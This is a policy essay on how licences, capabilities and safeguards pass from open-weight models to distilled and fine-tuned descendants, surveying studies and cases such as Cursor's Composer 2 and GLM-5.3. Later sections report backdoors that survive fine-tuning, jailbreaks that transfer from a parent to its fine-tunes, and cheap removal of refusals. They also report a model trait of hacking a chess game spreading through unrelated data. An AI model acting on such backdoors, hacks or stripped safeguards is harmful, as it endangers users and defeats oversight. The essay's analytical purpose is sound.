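| Apache 2.0 (Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer) | Licence text and notices | Nothing |

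None of these developers makes the creator of a derivative run the safety tests or report the accidents as the RAISE Act would have required. Their licence terms mostly protect the developer's name and forbid bad uses.

### Composer 2

Compliance with the Kimi paragraph came into question in March 2026. Cursor, an American company that sells an AI code editor, launched a coding model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, whose licence has the same paragraph with the K2.5 name in it. Users then reported finding a Kimi model name through the web address that Cursor's software used. One of them quoted the paragraph on Cursor's forum, in *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, and asked why the Kimi name was missing. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot's staff with establishing the origin, while eWeek's *Cursor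 AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* credits users.

Cursor confirmed the story. Lee Robinson, its vice-president of developer education, said that about a quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into the base and Cursor had done the rest. Cursor therefore used about three times as much computing as the original training, or nine times the European Commission's one-third threshold, and had probably become a provider in its own right under the Commission's test. Moonshot's paragraph has no such threshold, so Cursor could hardly argue that a model built on K2.5's weights was not a derivative work, however much training it added.

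Cursor probably also had enough revenue for the paragraph to apply. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's blog, cites reports that Cursor's revenue had passed $1 billion a year by November 2025. That is about $83 million a month, four times the limit.

Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a post quoted by Willison (2026) and said it was proud that Kimi K2.5 provided "the foundation". It added that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under "an authorized commercial partnership". An owner can grant a customer different terms from those it offers the public, so Cursor may never have owed the notice. The partnership's terms are private, so outsiders cannot tell whether Moonshot waived the notice in advance or chose not to insist on it.

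This episode gives some support to the case for licences. The two companies settled the matter within days, without a regulator, and Moonshot got publicity for its model. But Cursor's customers learned what they were using because of a slip in its software, and the licence gave them no right to demand the label once Moonshot was satisfied. A public duty to disclose a model's origin would have applied whatever the two companies agreed. Cursor has since begun training new models from scratch, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, and those will need no licence from Moonshot.

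### Whether a licence binds a stranger

Licences work best where the law already forbids copying. A copyright owner can sue anyone who copies the work without permission, even a stranger, so a downloader needs the licence and must accept its conditions. Free software relies on this. Under the GNU General Public License, anyone who distributes a modified program must offer it on the same terms, with its source code, and every recipient gets permission directly from the original author. In 2008 a US appeals court confirmed, in a dispute over software for model railways, that someone who ignores the conditions of an open-source licence can be liable for infringing copyright as well as for breaking a contract.

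Copyright may not cover model weights at all. It protects what a human author creates, and no human chooses the individual numbers in the weights. The expense of training does not help a developer's claim, because the US Supreme Court held in 1991, in a case about a telephone directory, that hard work alone earns no copyright. Developers can reply that their engineers chose the data and the design, and that the law protects compiled programs even though a machine produces the final code. That argument could succeed, but a compiled program is a translation of code that a programmer wrote, and it is hard to identify a text that the weights translate. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026), which checks licences along model lineages, describes the application of software-licence rules to AI models as unsettled.

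Even if copyright protected weights, it would cover fine-tunes much better than distilled models. S contains none of P's weights, so P's developer would have to find some other protected work that the second firm had copied. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* points out that a model can have a much wider range of derivatives than a program can, including fine-tunes, outputs and models distilled from those outputs. Software licences were not written to cover most of these.

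Without copyright, the licence is only a contract, though a contract can cover material that nobody owns. In 1996 a US appeals court held a man to the licence that came with a CD of telephone listings, although it assumed that the listings had no copyright. It also observed that the licence would not have affected someone who found the CD in the street. People who download model weights are often in the same position, because anyone can upload a copy under a new name and leave out the terms.

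Meta tries to bind such people with its "by using" wording, but American courts usually want evidence that people had fair notice of the terms. In 2002 an appeals court applying California law refused to hold people to a licence for free Netscape software, because they could download it without scrolling down to the terms. Meta and Google both chose California law for their licences. Federal copyright law can also override a contract that tries to control copying. On that ground, an appeals court in 2022 rejected a claim by Genius, a song lyrics website, that Google had broken the site's terms by copying its transcriptions.

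Terms about outputs are weaker still. Google claims no rights in Gemma's outputs, and the US Copyright Office considers text to have no author if a machine produced it without enough human control. Suppose a Gemma user posts 800,000 of the model's answers online and a stranger trains a new model on them to imitate Gemma. The new model fits Google's definition of a derivative, but its maker has never used Gemma and may never have seen the terms. Google would have to argue that the maker agreed to them by using his own model. The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GNU licence, has likewise long told programmers that copyright in a program generally gives them no say over what other people produce with it.

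Copyleft licences also fit badly with use policies. The current GNU licence lets recipients remove most extra restrictions, so they could remove an added ban on surveillance. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* finds the same conflict between use policies and standard open-source licences, and concludes that the licence often prevails. A developer who wants to pass on a ban on certain uses therefore has to write a special licence, which has much less case law behind it.

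### How often the terms survive

Researchers have studied what happens to licences in practice mostly by comparing the licence labels on a parent model and its descendants. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) examined 320,065 links between parents and children among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. The licence changed in 14.98 per cent of these links, or about 48,000. The changes were mostly from the stricter Gemma, Llama and RAIL licences to permissive ones. The most common replacements for Gemma's terms were Apache 2.0 and MIT, which contain none of Google's restrictions.

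Some of those changes are lawful, such as adding terms to a permissive licence. But more than 60 per cent of the licences on the site are Apache or MIT, and derivatives that keep those licences had almost no obligations to drop. The rate of change among strict licences is therefore probably well above 15 per cent.

Far fewer licence terms survive when programmers put a model into an application, a loss that *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls "license drift". The paper traced popular models into 136,375 software projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. By the paper's rules, 35.5 per cent of 362,424 links between a model and a project conflicted with the model's licence. Of the projects using a model with an AI-specific licence, such as Llama's or a RAIL, only 0.4 per cent also had one.

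The 35.5 per cent figure depends heavily on which compatibility rules are applied. When the team used the European Commission's table for ordinary software licences, the rate fell to 3.2 per cent, because that table does not cover AI-specific terms. About 85 per cent of the conflicts involved a model with an AI-specific licence in a project labelled with a permissive one. But a programmer can license their own code under MIT while Llama stays under its own licence. Many of these projects contain no weights, only a line of code that fetches the model from Hugging Face, where the model's own terms apply. Jewitt and colleagues hold that the project must still include those terms, but if they are wrong, many of the conflicts disappear.

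In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), much of the same team, traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. They found that AI-specific licences survived 4.2 per cent of the steps from model to application, ten times the earlier figure but still very low. StarCoder, a code-writing model with use restrictions, had 321 applications with a known licence, and 314 of them had dropped its label. Copyleft licences survived 39 per cent of such steps. Jewitt and colleagues attribute the higher rate to decades of software tools that warn programmers about copyleft. No one has yet built such tools for AI licences. Their sample covers only models that declare their training data, about 7 per cent of those on Hugging Face, so it may not represent the rest.

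Developers often fail to meet even the lightest licence duties. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 95.8 per cent of 4,077 models with permissive labels did not include the licence text, even though doing so takes only one file. Where a model did have complete notices, only 5.75 per cent of the applications built on it kept them. People who neglect a duty that takes a minute are more likely to be unaware of it than to be hiding anything. Hobbyists would be just as unaware of a public rule that relied on them to record a model's origin, unless the host enforced it.

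Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, report licence conflicts in 52 per cent of 68,778 chains, but they count an MIT-licensed project that uses an Apache-licensed model as a conflict, which few lawyers would worry about. Their follow-up is more informative, because they reported 60 conflicts to developers, who confirmed 11 and had fixed 8 by the time the team wrote up the results. Six of the 11 confirmed conflicts involved AI-specific licences.

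### Terms that nobody has to set

If a hobbyist releases a model derived from Gemma without Google's restrictions, Google can sue him but has little reason to, because he has no money and his model may be good publicity for Gemma. Someone harmed by the model has more reason to sue but is not a party to the licence. Volunteers and companies enforce copyleft in free software because they want the source code back, but a developer gains nothing comparable from enforcing a ban on medical advice.

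Licences also do little about the models descended from P. The second firm broke P's terms of service, and P's developer can sue it if a court will hear the case. But the firm published S, and if it chose Apache 2.0, the makers of F and M only have to include a few notices and have no obligations to P's developer. Supporters of this view can accept that result and leave dangerous models to other laws, as supporters of punishing extraction do.

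Licences are less reliable when developers are under pressure to please their customers. In December 2025 *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that models whose licences include use policies were gaining downloads at the expense of fully open ones. Google and Meta have since moved their new open models towards fully open licences. A hobbyist who fine-tunes Gemma 3 must pass on Google's list of forbidden uses to everyone who downloads the result. If he switches to Gemma 4, which is more capable, he can leave the list out.

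## How much a distilled model takes from its teacher

Google's old Gemma terms and New York's repealed clause both put duties on distilled models. Those duties make sense only if distillation passes on something worth regulating. How much it passes on depends partly on the student and partly on what the student's maker can get from the teacher.

### Four ways to learn from a teacher

Before a language model writes a token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. In the technical sense of distillation, which Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, the student learns to match those probabilities. If the teacher's scores are z₁, z₂ and so on, the probability of token i is

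pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

Here τ is the temperature, which controls how evenly the probability is spread. Three tokens with scores of 4, 2 and 0 get 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 per cent at a temperature of 1, and 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 per cent at a temperature of 2. If the student's own probabilities at the same temperature are qᵢ, training reduces the loss

L = τ² Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

averaged over every position in the text. The loss reaches zero only when the two sets of probabilities match, and the factor τ² keeps the training steps at roughly the same size when the temperature changes. A higher temperature gives more weight to tokens the teacher nearly chose, which the finished text leaves out. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used a newer variant in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each position, so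 that training corrects the student's own mistakes.

Most people now use "distillation" more loosely, to mean training on the teacher's text. The student's maker sees only the token the teacher chose at each position, and training raises the student's probability for that token. The text may also include the reasoning the teacher writes out before an answer, which gives the student many intermediate steps to learn from, while the answer alone may be a single number.

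In the fourth method, the student writes several answers, the teacher grades them, and reinforcement learning makes the highly graded answers more likely. The training data need not include the teacher's own text. Anthropic says labs can also have a teacher write tens of thousands of tasks for this kind of training.

| What the student learns from | Available to someone with the teacher's weights? | Available to a customer of a closed model? |
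|---|---|---|
| Full output probabilities | Yes | No |
| Text of the answers | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning | Yes | Usually a summary at most, unless the customer gets round the restriction |
| Grades | Yes | Yes, but expensive in bulk |

*DistillGuard* (2026), a study of defences against distillation, confirms that customers have no access to the probabilities. The second firm therefore had a less informative source than Meta did when it distilled its own Muse model. Results from a developer that owns both models may overstate what an outsider could achieve.

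### From copied style to copied skill

In 2023 several developers reported that small open models trained on ChatGPT's answers nearly equalled ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. About 70 crowd workers then compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written them. The workers rated roughly 70 per cent of the imitation model's answers at least as good as ChatGPT's.

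The same training did not improve on the base models in benchmarks of knowledge and coding, though, and sometimes made scores worse. The students had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and crowd workers often missed their factual errors. Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better. A student trained on about 6,000 factual questions with ChatGPT's answers came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on questions of that kind.

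DeepSeek got a very different result in January 2025 from training Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, on about 800,000 samples. For the reasoning samples, it kept only correct responses, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the students outperformed the existing instruction-tuned versions of the same models. The two largest students also beat OpenAI's o1-mini at mathematics and coding, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025).

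On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, R1 scored 79.8 per cent. Its 32-billion-weight student scored 72.6 and its 1.5-billion-weight student scored 28.9. DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-weight base model by reinforcement learning alone, without R1's answers, and that version scored only 47.0. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that distillation also outperformed DeepSeek's other attempts to train small models directly.

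The two results are compatible. DeepSeek had better base models, checked the reasoning samples, and concentrated on skills that it then tested, much as Gudibande and colleagues did in their successful narrow experiment. Datasets had also grown. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* puts Stanford Alpaca, from 2023, at about 10 million tokens and OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, at about 10 billion.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) offers a closer test of the second firm's position. It trained the small open model Llama-3.2-3B on reasoning traces from three commercial models, and trained a control version on questions and answers alone.

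| Training data | School word problems (GSM8K) | Harder mathematics (MATH) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview traces | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 traces | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini traces | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The traces greatly improved the student's results on the word problems. On the harder problems, they added only one to five points to what the student had gained from questions and answers. Even the large gain is open to interpretation, because the student may have learned to write out working it could already do. Summaries of the reasoning helped less than full traces but still helped, so showing only summaries reduces what a student gains from the teacher's reasoning but does not eliminate it.

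The quality of the teacher also matters. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) used two teachers, each with 8 billion weights, to each train a student with fewer than a billion weights to summarise articles. Only one teacher reasoned before answering. Its student scored 75.1 for summary quality, while the other student scored 56.9, no better than an untrained model.

A good teacher cannot make up for a student that is too small. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), the teacher was a procedure that called a model up to 85 times per problem. A student with 1.7 billion weights stayed well below the teacher even when the researchers retrained all its weights, but a student with 4 billion outperformed the teacher. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that a student with 0.6 billion weights got a more useful training signal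 from a correct solution in its own style than from a much larger teacher. On several tasks in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), at least one student scored lower after distillation than before.

### Whether safeguards survive

A student learns a teacher's refusals only from examples of them, and a firm collecting useful answers has little reason to ask questions that P will refuse. Many developers also run separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Those programs stay on the developer's machines, so the second firm can't copy them by collecting P's text.

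The student may also lose safeguards it already had. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) distilled only harmless instruction-following into safety-trained models. Across several model families, the students became better at their tasks but complied with harmful requests more often. The researchers trained only adapters, so retraining all the weights might have a larger or smaller effect.

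Adding refusals to the data does not reliably fix this. For *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), researchers collected 28,190 refusals from o1-mini and trained other models on its responses, expecting them to resist jailbreaks better. Instead, the trained models became worse at resisting jailbreaks, and their reasoning scores fell. One possible explanation is that o1-mini's reasoning before it refused was hidden, so the students were trained only on the final refusals.

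Other results are mixed. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared distilled reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned ones. On harmless prompts, the distilled models more often produced toxic text (20.3 per cent against 17.7 per cent) and stereotypes (10.5 per cent against 4.9 per cent). But in one test that tried to extract private information, they leaked it less often (49.7 per cent against 96.5 per cent). In *ThinkSafe* (2026), a model distilled from R1 became 25.3 per cent safer after training on safety data from a Qwen model, but lost some reasoning ability.

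A more capable teacher also does not guarantee a safer student. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that the safety gap between teacher and student did not rise or fall with the teacher's size or ability.

Anthropic is therefore right that nobody should rely on a teacher's safeguards carrying over. Its warning is about illicit distillation, but these experiments give no reason to think that safeguards carry over better when the developer permits it. A university that distilled P with its developer's permission would face the same problem, and either the university or an illicit distiller could add its own safeguards afterwards.

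### Dangerous skills from harmless-looking answers

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that P's safeguards only weakly prevent S from learning dangerous capabilities, even when they keep dangerous answers out of the training data. The researchers trained open-weight models on harmless-looking answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and tested them on eight tasks related to chemical weapons. In the strongest case, Llama 3.3 70B, the training closed about 39 per cent of the performance gap between the original Llama and a version of Claude with its safeguards bypassed.

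The improvement came from the teacher's answers. Training on textbooks, or on answers the open model had written itself, gave little benefit or made the results worse. With answers from a newer teacher, Claude 4 Opus, Llama closed 71 per cent of the same gap. Safeguards helped somewhat, since in a separate comparison using the older Claude, harmless-looking answers closed 33.7 per cent of the gap and openly harmful ones closed 50.9 per cent.

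These percentages are based on another language model's grading of the answers, and do not directly measure what a person could do with the model. The grader agreed with human experts about which of two answers was better 88 per cent of the time, but it lowered the score for only about half of the mistakes that the researchers had deliberately inserted, even though one mistake can make a procedure fail.

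Even so, the result strengthens the case for obligations that follow a model to its descendants. S could become more dangerous because of P even if P's developer blocked every dangerous answer. The danger also grew as the teacher improved, which anyone who wants to regulate S because of its parent needs to show.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also inherit a trait from data that has no apparent connection with it, which is called subliminal learning. In the original experiments, researchers instructed a teacher to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a student on the numbers. The student then showed a preference for owls. According to *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), the preference transferred when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not between GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model.

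A student model can pick up traits from its teacher that never appear in its training data. The usual explanation is that when both models start with the same weights and the teacher's then shift slightly, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs tends to shift the student's weights in a similar direction.

Dubiński and colleagues showed that a teacher can pass on more than preferences this way. They trained a teacher to count letters, raising its accuracy from 27.3 to 95.2 per cent. Training a student on 11,000 of that teacher's answers to unrelated instructions raised the student's accuracy from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent. Another teacher learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on that teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5 per cent of prompts with female names and for none with male names. A third student,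 trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at chess by hacking the game, tried to hack in 58.3 per cent of games, against 10.9 per cent for the unmodified model.

Some of these results required access to the teacher's probabilities, which P's customers lack. The chess student trained on those probabilities. So did a student that learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, and it accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in those outputs. When the researchers repeated that experiment with the teacher's text alone, the student accounted for none of the variation. Letter counting did transfer through text alone.

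Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a common way of training adapters. In their experiments it disappeared when they trained all the weights, and usually faded when they changed the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when training all the weights. Both results could be correct, because Tang and colleagues used a model with only 160 million weights, while Nief and colleagues worked mainly with models of 4 and 7 billion.

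P and S have different base models, so it matters whether traits cross between families. Tang and colleagues found that they can, though weakly. Among students whose preference for the chosen animal exceeded that of every control model, the preference typically rose by 35 percentage points when teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, and by 2.5 points between the Pythia and OLMo families. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student trained on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that favoured cats named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, but a Llama student did so in only a few per cent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. Earlier work cited in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* suggests that ordinary prose carries traits between families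 better than numbers do.

Subliminal learning is therefore a modest worry for S and a larger one for models that share a base. Thousands of hobbyists fine-tune the same few open models, and one hobbyist may train a model on the outputs of another's. Hugging Face's categories would not cover that link.

### How much of Chinese progress comes from distillation

Anthropic wrote in February that Chinese labs' rapid advances depend "in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". In AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's unanimous vote for H.R. 8283 suggests that many members of Congress take the threat seriously. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disputed the official's account,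 telling Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

It is well documented that Chinese researchers distil American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records, including a 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help train a Qwen model. But such records don't show how good the models would have been without distillation.

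Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and worked on the open model Olmo 3, considers the effect of distillation real but not crucial. In February, Lambert judged DeepSeek's reported exchanges with Claude too few to matter, but thought Moonshot's and MiniMax's could have meaningfully improved their models. Lambert estimated that those two companies' exchanges might have yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens together, compared with 20 billion in the dataset for the comparable stage of Olmo 3. In September, Anthropic reported a much larger number of exchanges for Alibaba. At Lambert's rate of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's alone would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens.

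In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert explains that labs mainly use a teacher's reasoning early in post-training to get a model started, then rely on long reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts. As labs have expanded that later stage, the teacher's contribution has shrunk. Using a top model as a grader throughout would be expensive and wouldn't help much. Lambert also thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have influenced Kimi K3, contrary to the White House's accusation against Moonshot.

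*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, makes a similar case and points to R1-Zero, an earlier version of R1. DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples, and its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek has also said R1's success did not depend on training on rivals' outputs. Some ChatGPT answers may still have entered the training data of R1's base model through ordinary web pages.

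Fedasiuk wants sanctions for the fraud, but credits DeepSeek's efficiency mostly to its reinforcement learning and regards Moonshot's work on swarms of agents as the company's own. Interconnected's *why do some chinese ai labs distill* predicts that losing access to American models would be a temporary setback, and would most hurt independent labs that lack a large technology company's data.

Anthropic gains if the government restrains its competitors, while Lambert and the Zyphra developer both work on models trained partly on other models' outputs. The two sides may also be answering different questions. Reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds occasionally, so a little teacher data at the start can save a great deal of later work, even if most of the measured improvement comes afterwards. This is consistent with DeepSeek's results, in which the large model reached a high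 score without a teacher but the 32-billion-weight model did much better with one than without. Distillation probably helps labs with weaker models or less computing power most, so a single figure for "Chinese progress" is misleading.

Benchmark scores can't show how much a distilled model takes from its teacher. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from a Washington think tank, shows the gap between US and Chinese models on one combined index falling from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widening to 9 by November 2025. The think tank acknowledges that such data cannot separate Chinese labs' own progress from gains due to distillation.

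The clearest evidence would come from training the same model twice with the same reinforcement learning, once with the American outputs and once without. Labs routinely run smaller versions of this experiment, and their records would show how each batch of data changed the scores. Anthropic knows which skills each lab targeted and when, so outside researchers could make a rougher comparison by checking whether those skills improved faster than others and whether progress slowed after Anthropic closed the accounts. The anonymous report that better defences had delayed Zhipu's GLM-5.5 is a hint of such a slowdown, though the new chip rules could explain some of the delay.

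tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate "homegrown" abilities from those derived from the United States, which include distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. They single out distillation because its influence is plausibly significant and it may be easier to stop than the others. For a sanctions policy, that may matter more than its exact share.

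### Descent or direct testing

The models distilled from R1 learned from the same 800,000 samples and scored from 28.9 to 72.6 per cent on the same mathematics test. A regulator who knew only that they came from R1 could not have told them apart. Testing S would reveal much more about what it can do than knowing that it came from P, and would also cover whatever the second firm added.

Tests don't catch everything, however. The student that learned to answer in French behaved normally unless a prompt contained a female name, and a tester who didn't know the trigger might never have found it. If S's maker had to name P, testers would know which dangerous abilities and known flaws to look for. This is a good argument for making distillers disclose the teacher and test for its worst abilities, but it only weakly supports giving S all of P's duties automatically, since S may have inherited very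 little.

DeepSeek's distilled models gained a lot of ability from very little computing, which is a problem for rules that rely on compute thresholds alone. Regulators would have to test such models to find the dangerous ones.

Punishing unauthorised distillation could slow the labs that depend on it most, but a student model distilled with permission can pick up the same dangerous skills. The teacher's developer can ban chemical weapons work in its licence, but if the student doesn't refuse such requests, only the student's developer can add that safeguard.

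## What a fine-tuned model keeps and loses

F's maker starts from a copy of S's weights, so before any further training, F can do everything S can and refuses everything S refuses. Training on his own collection of texts then changes some of these abilities and refusals. The results of a safety test of S apply to F only where the features it measured survive that training.

### Why knowledge stays and behaviour shifts

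A model learns its facts and skills from trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning changes the weights only as far as this improves the model's predictions on the new examples, so a few million tokens of medical notes are unlikely to change much of what it knows about chemistry or code. Long training on a narrow subject can weaken other skills, but few hobbyists train for that long.

Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests well after its original training run, and with much less data. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews research on why fine-tuning undoes this safety training so easily. Safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer and a small share of the weights, and further training quickly moves a model back towards behaviour it learned in the original run.

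The first tokens of an answer matter because a model tends to continue whatever it has begun. Suppose, to simplify, that it can open its answer in only two ways, by refusing or by complying. If refusing scores 3 points higher, the model refuses 95 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1. If fine-tuning shifts the scores by 6 points, so that complying is 3 points higher, it refuses 5 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning can do this without changing the knowledge that goes into the rest of the answer.

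Someone who checks only whether a fine-tuned model does its job may not notice that it has lost safeguards. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, found that after harmless fine-tuning, the pictures often matched the request as well as before, or better, but the models again produced harmful content.

### Abilities can also grow

A parent's abilities are a good guide to a derivative's as long as the extra training is modest. More extensive training can make them a poor guide, as two models that Zhipu released in the summer of 2026 show. On the newer model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu writes that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the training that follows the long first run on general text.

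| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 54.7 | 62.5 |
| Finding software flaws (CyberGym) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| Exploiting known flaws (ExploitBench) | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| Exploitation tasks solved in two hours, out of 869 (ExploitGym) | 29 | 105 |

The general scores rose a little, while the ability to turn a flaw into a working attack more than doubled. Zhipu says this ability developed faster than it expected. A regulator who had tested GLM-5.2 and assumed that another model from the same base would be similar would have been badly wrong. Post-training on this scale is too expensive for hobbyists, but not for other companies.

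### Backdoors and shared weaknesses

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Someone may plant one in a model before publishing it, and it can survive fine-tuning by people who build on that model. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor that made a model reveal its confidential instructions, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic. The backdoor still worked about 40 per cent of the time. The model sorted articles with 91.55 per cent accuracy, against 91.68 per cent for one fine-tuned from a clean base, so an ordinary performance check would not have exposed the backdoor.

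*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested many backdoors and found that ordinary later fine-tuning could erase a backdoor, weaken it, leave it working or reroute it. The paper also cites earlier work in which adversarial training, meant to remove backdoor behaviour, may instead have taught models to recognise their triggers better. A backdoor in S is therefore a good reason to inspect F, but it does not prove that F has one.

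Derivatives also share their parents' weaknesses to jailbreaks. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found attacks on several open models and tried them on five fine-tunes of each. Attacks found on a fine-tune's own parent worked significantly better than attacks found on unrelated models. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on a public parent and use it against a company's private fine-tune without testing it there first. For the same reason, a warning about S would be useful to everyone who has built on S, but nobody knows who they are.

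Other flaws seem to pass less often from parent models to their children. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 16,977 models on Hugging Face flagged as vulnerable. Of these, 3,765 listed a parent model, but only 57 of the parents were flagged too. Unless the study overlooked many flawed parents, checking parents alone would have missed nearly all of the flawed children. Flaws that do pass on can spread widely, since 136 of the flagged models had 419 fine-tuned children between them.

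Products built on an adapted model carry most of what the original model learned in training, but its behaviour is much less certain to survive. The House Homeland Security Committee makes no such distinction, writing that each product carries "the original model's training and behavior".

### What it costs to remove refusals

Deliberately removing a model's refusals has been cheap for years. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Lermen and Rogers-Smith on Meta's Llama 2 chat models and Mixtral, a French open-weight model. The original models refused every unsafe request in the test, but after inexpensive fine-tuning they refused about 1 per cent.

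Removing the refusals of a far more capable model still costs little. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, and an Anthropic analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), found that it could build complete attacks on software by itself. In a blog post about the analysis, *Open weights, no brakes*, Vonk (2026) reports that Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to remove the model's refusals. Its refusal rate for clearly harmful requests fell from more than 90 per cent to between 2 and 12 per cent, while its score on science questions did not fall. Anthropic estimated that a practised team could do the same for about $1,200. The House Homeland Security Committee's November report likewise puts the cost at "a few thousand dollars in compute".

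According to Vonk, other people posted modified versions of GLM-5.3 online within days of its release. It is hard to say how much danger they added. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past the original model's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time, and the 64 per cent figure came from a technique that did not change the weights. When the original model is this easy to misuse, a derivative without refusals mostly saves the attacker some effort. Vonk points out that Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. Zhipu says it held back the weights for two weeks to finish safety work.

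Stronger refusals would not have changed the outcome much. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models, but noted that people who run such a model themselves can get round even robust safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to advanced models, observes that the developer of a closed model has more control, because it can detect when a customer uses its fine-tuning service to remove refusals and can then withdraw access.

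People also remove safeguards by accident. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* cites a Llama 2 chat model that became less safe after training on school mathematics problems. In *CyberLLMInstruct* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on cybersecurity data and compared them with the originals on ten kinds of vulnerability. Security scores fell in every category for every model. Cybersecurity data is unusually risky, but few people would expect mathematics exercises to affect whether a model helps with harmful requests.

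### Attempts to make safeguards last

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to train a model so that later fine-tuning cannot easily undo its safeguards. The inventors often report that their defences survive thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When outsiders attacked them, the best defences lasted only several hundred steps, according to a review cited in *TamperBench* (2026). *TamperBench* provides a common set of tests for comparing such claims, and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models.

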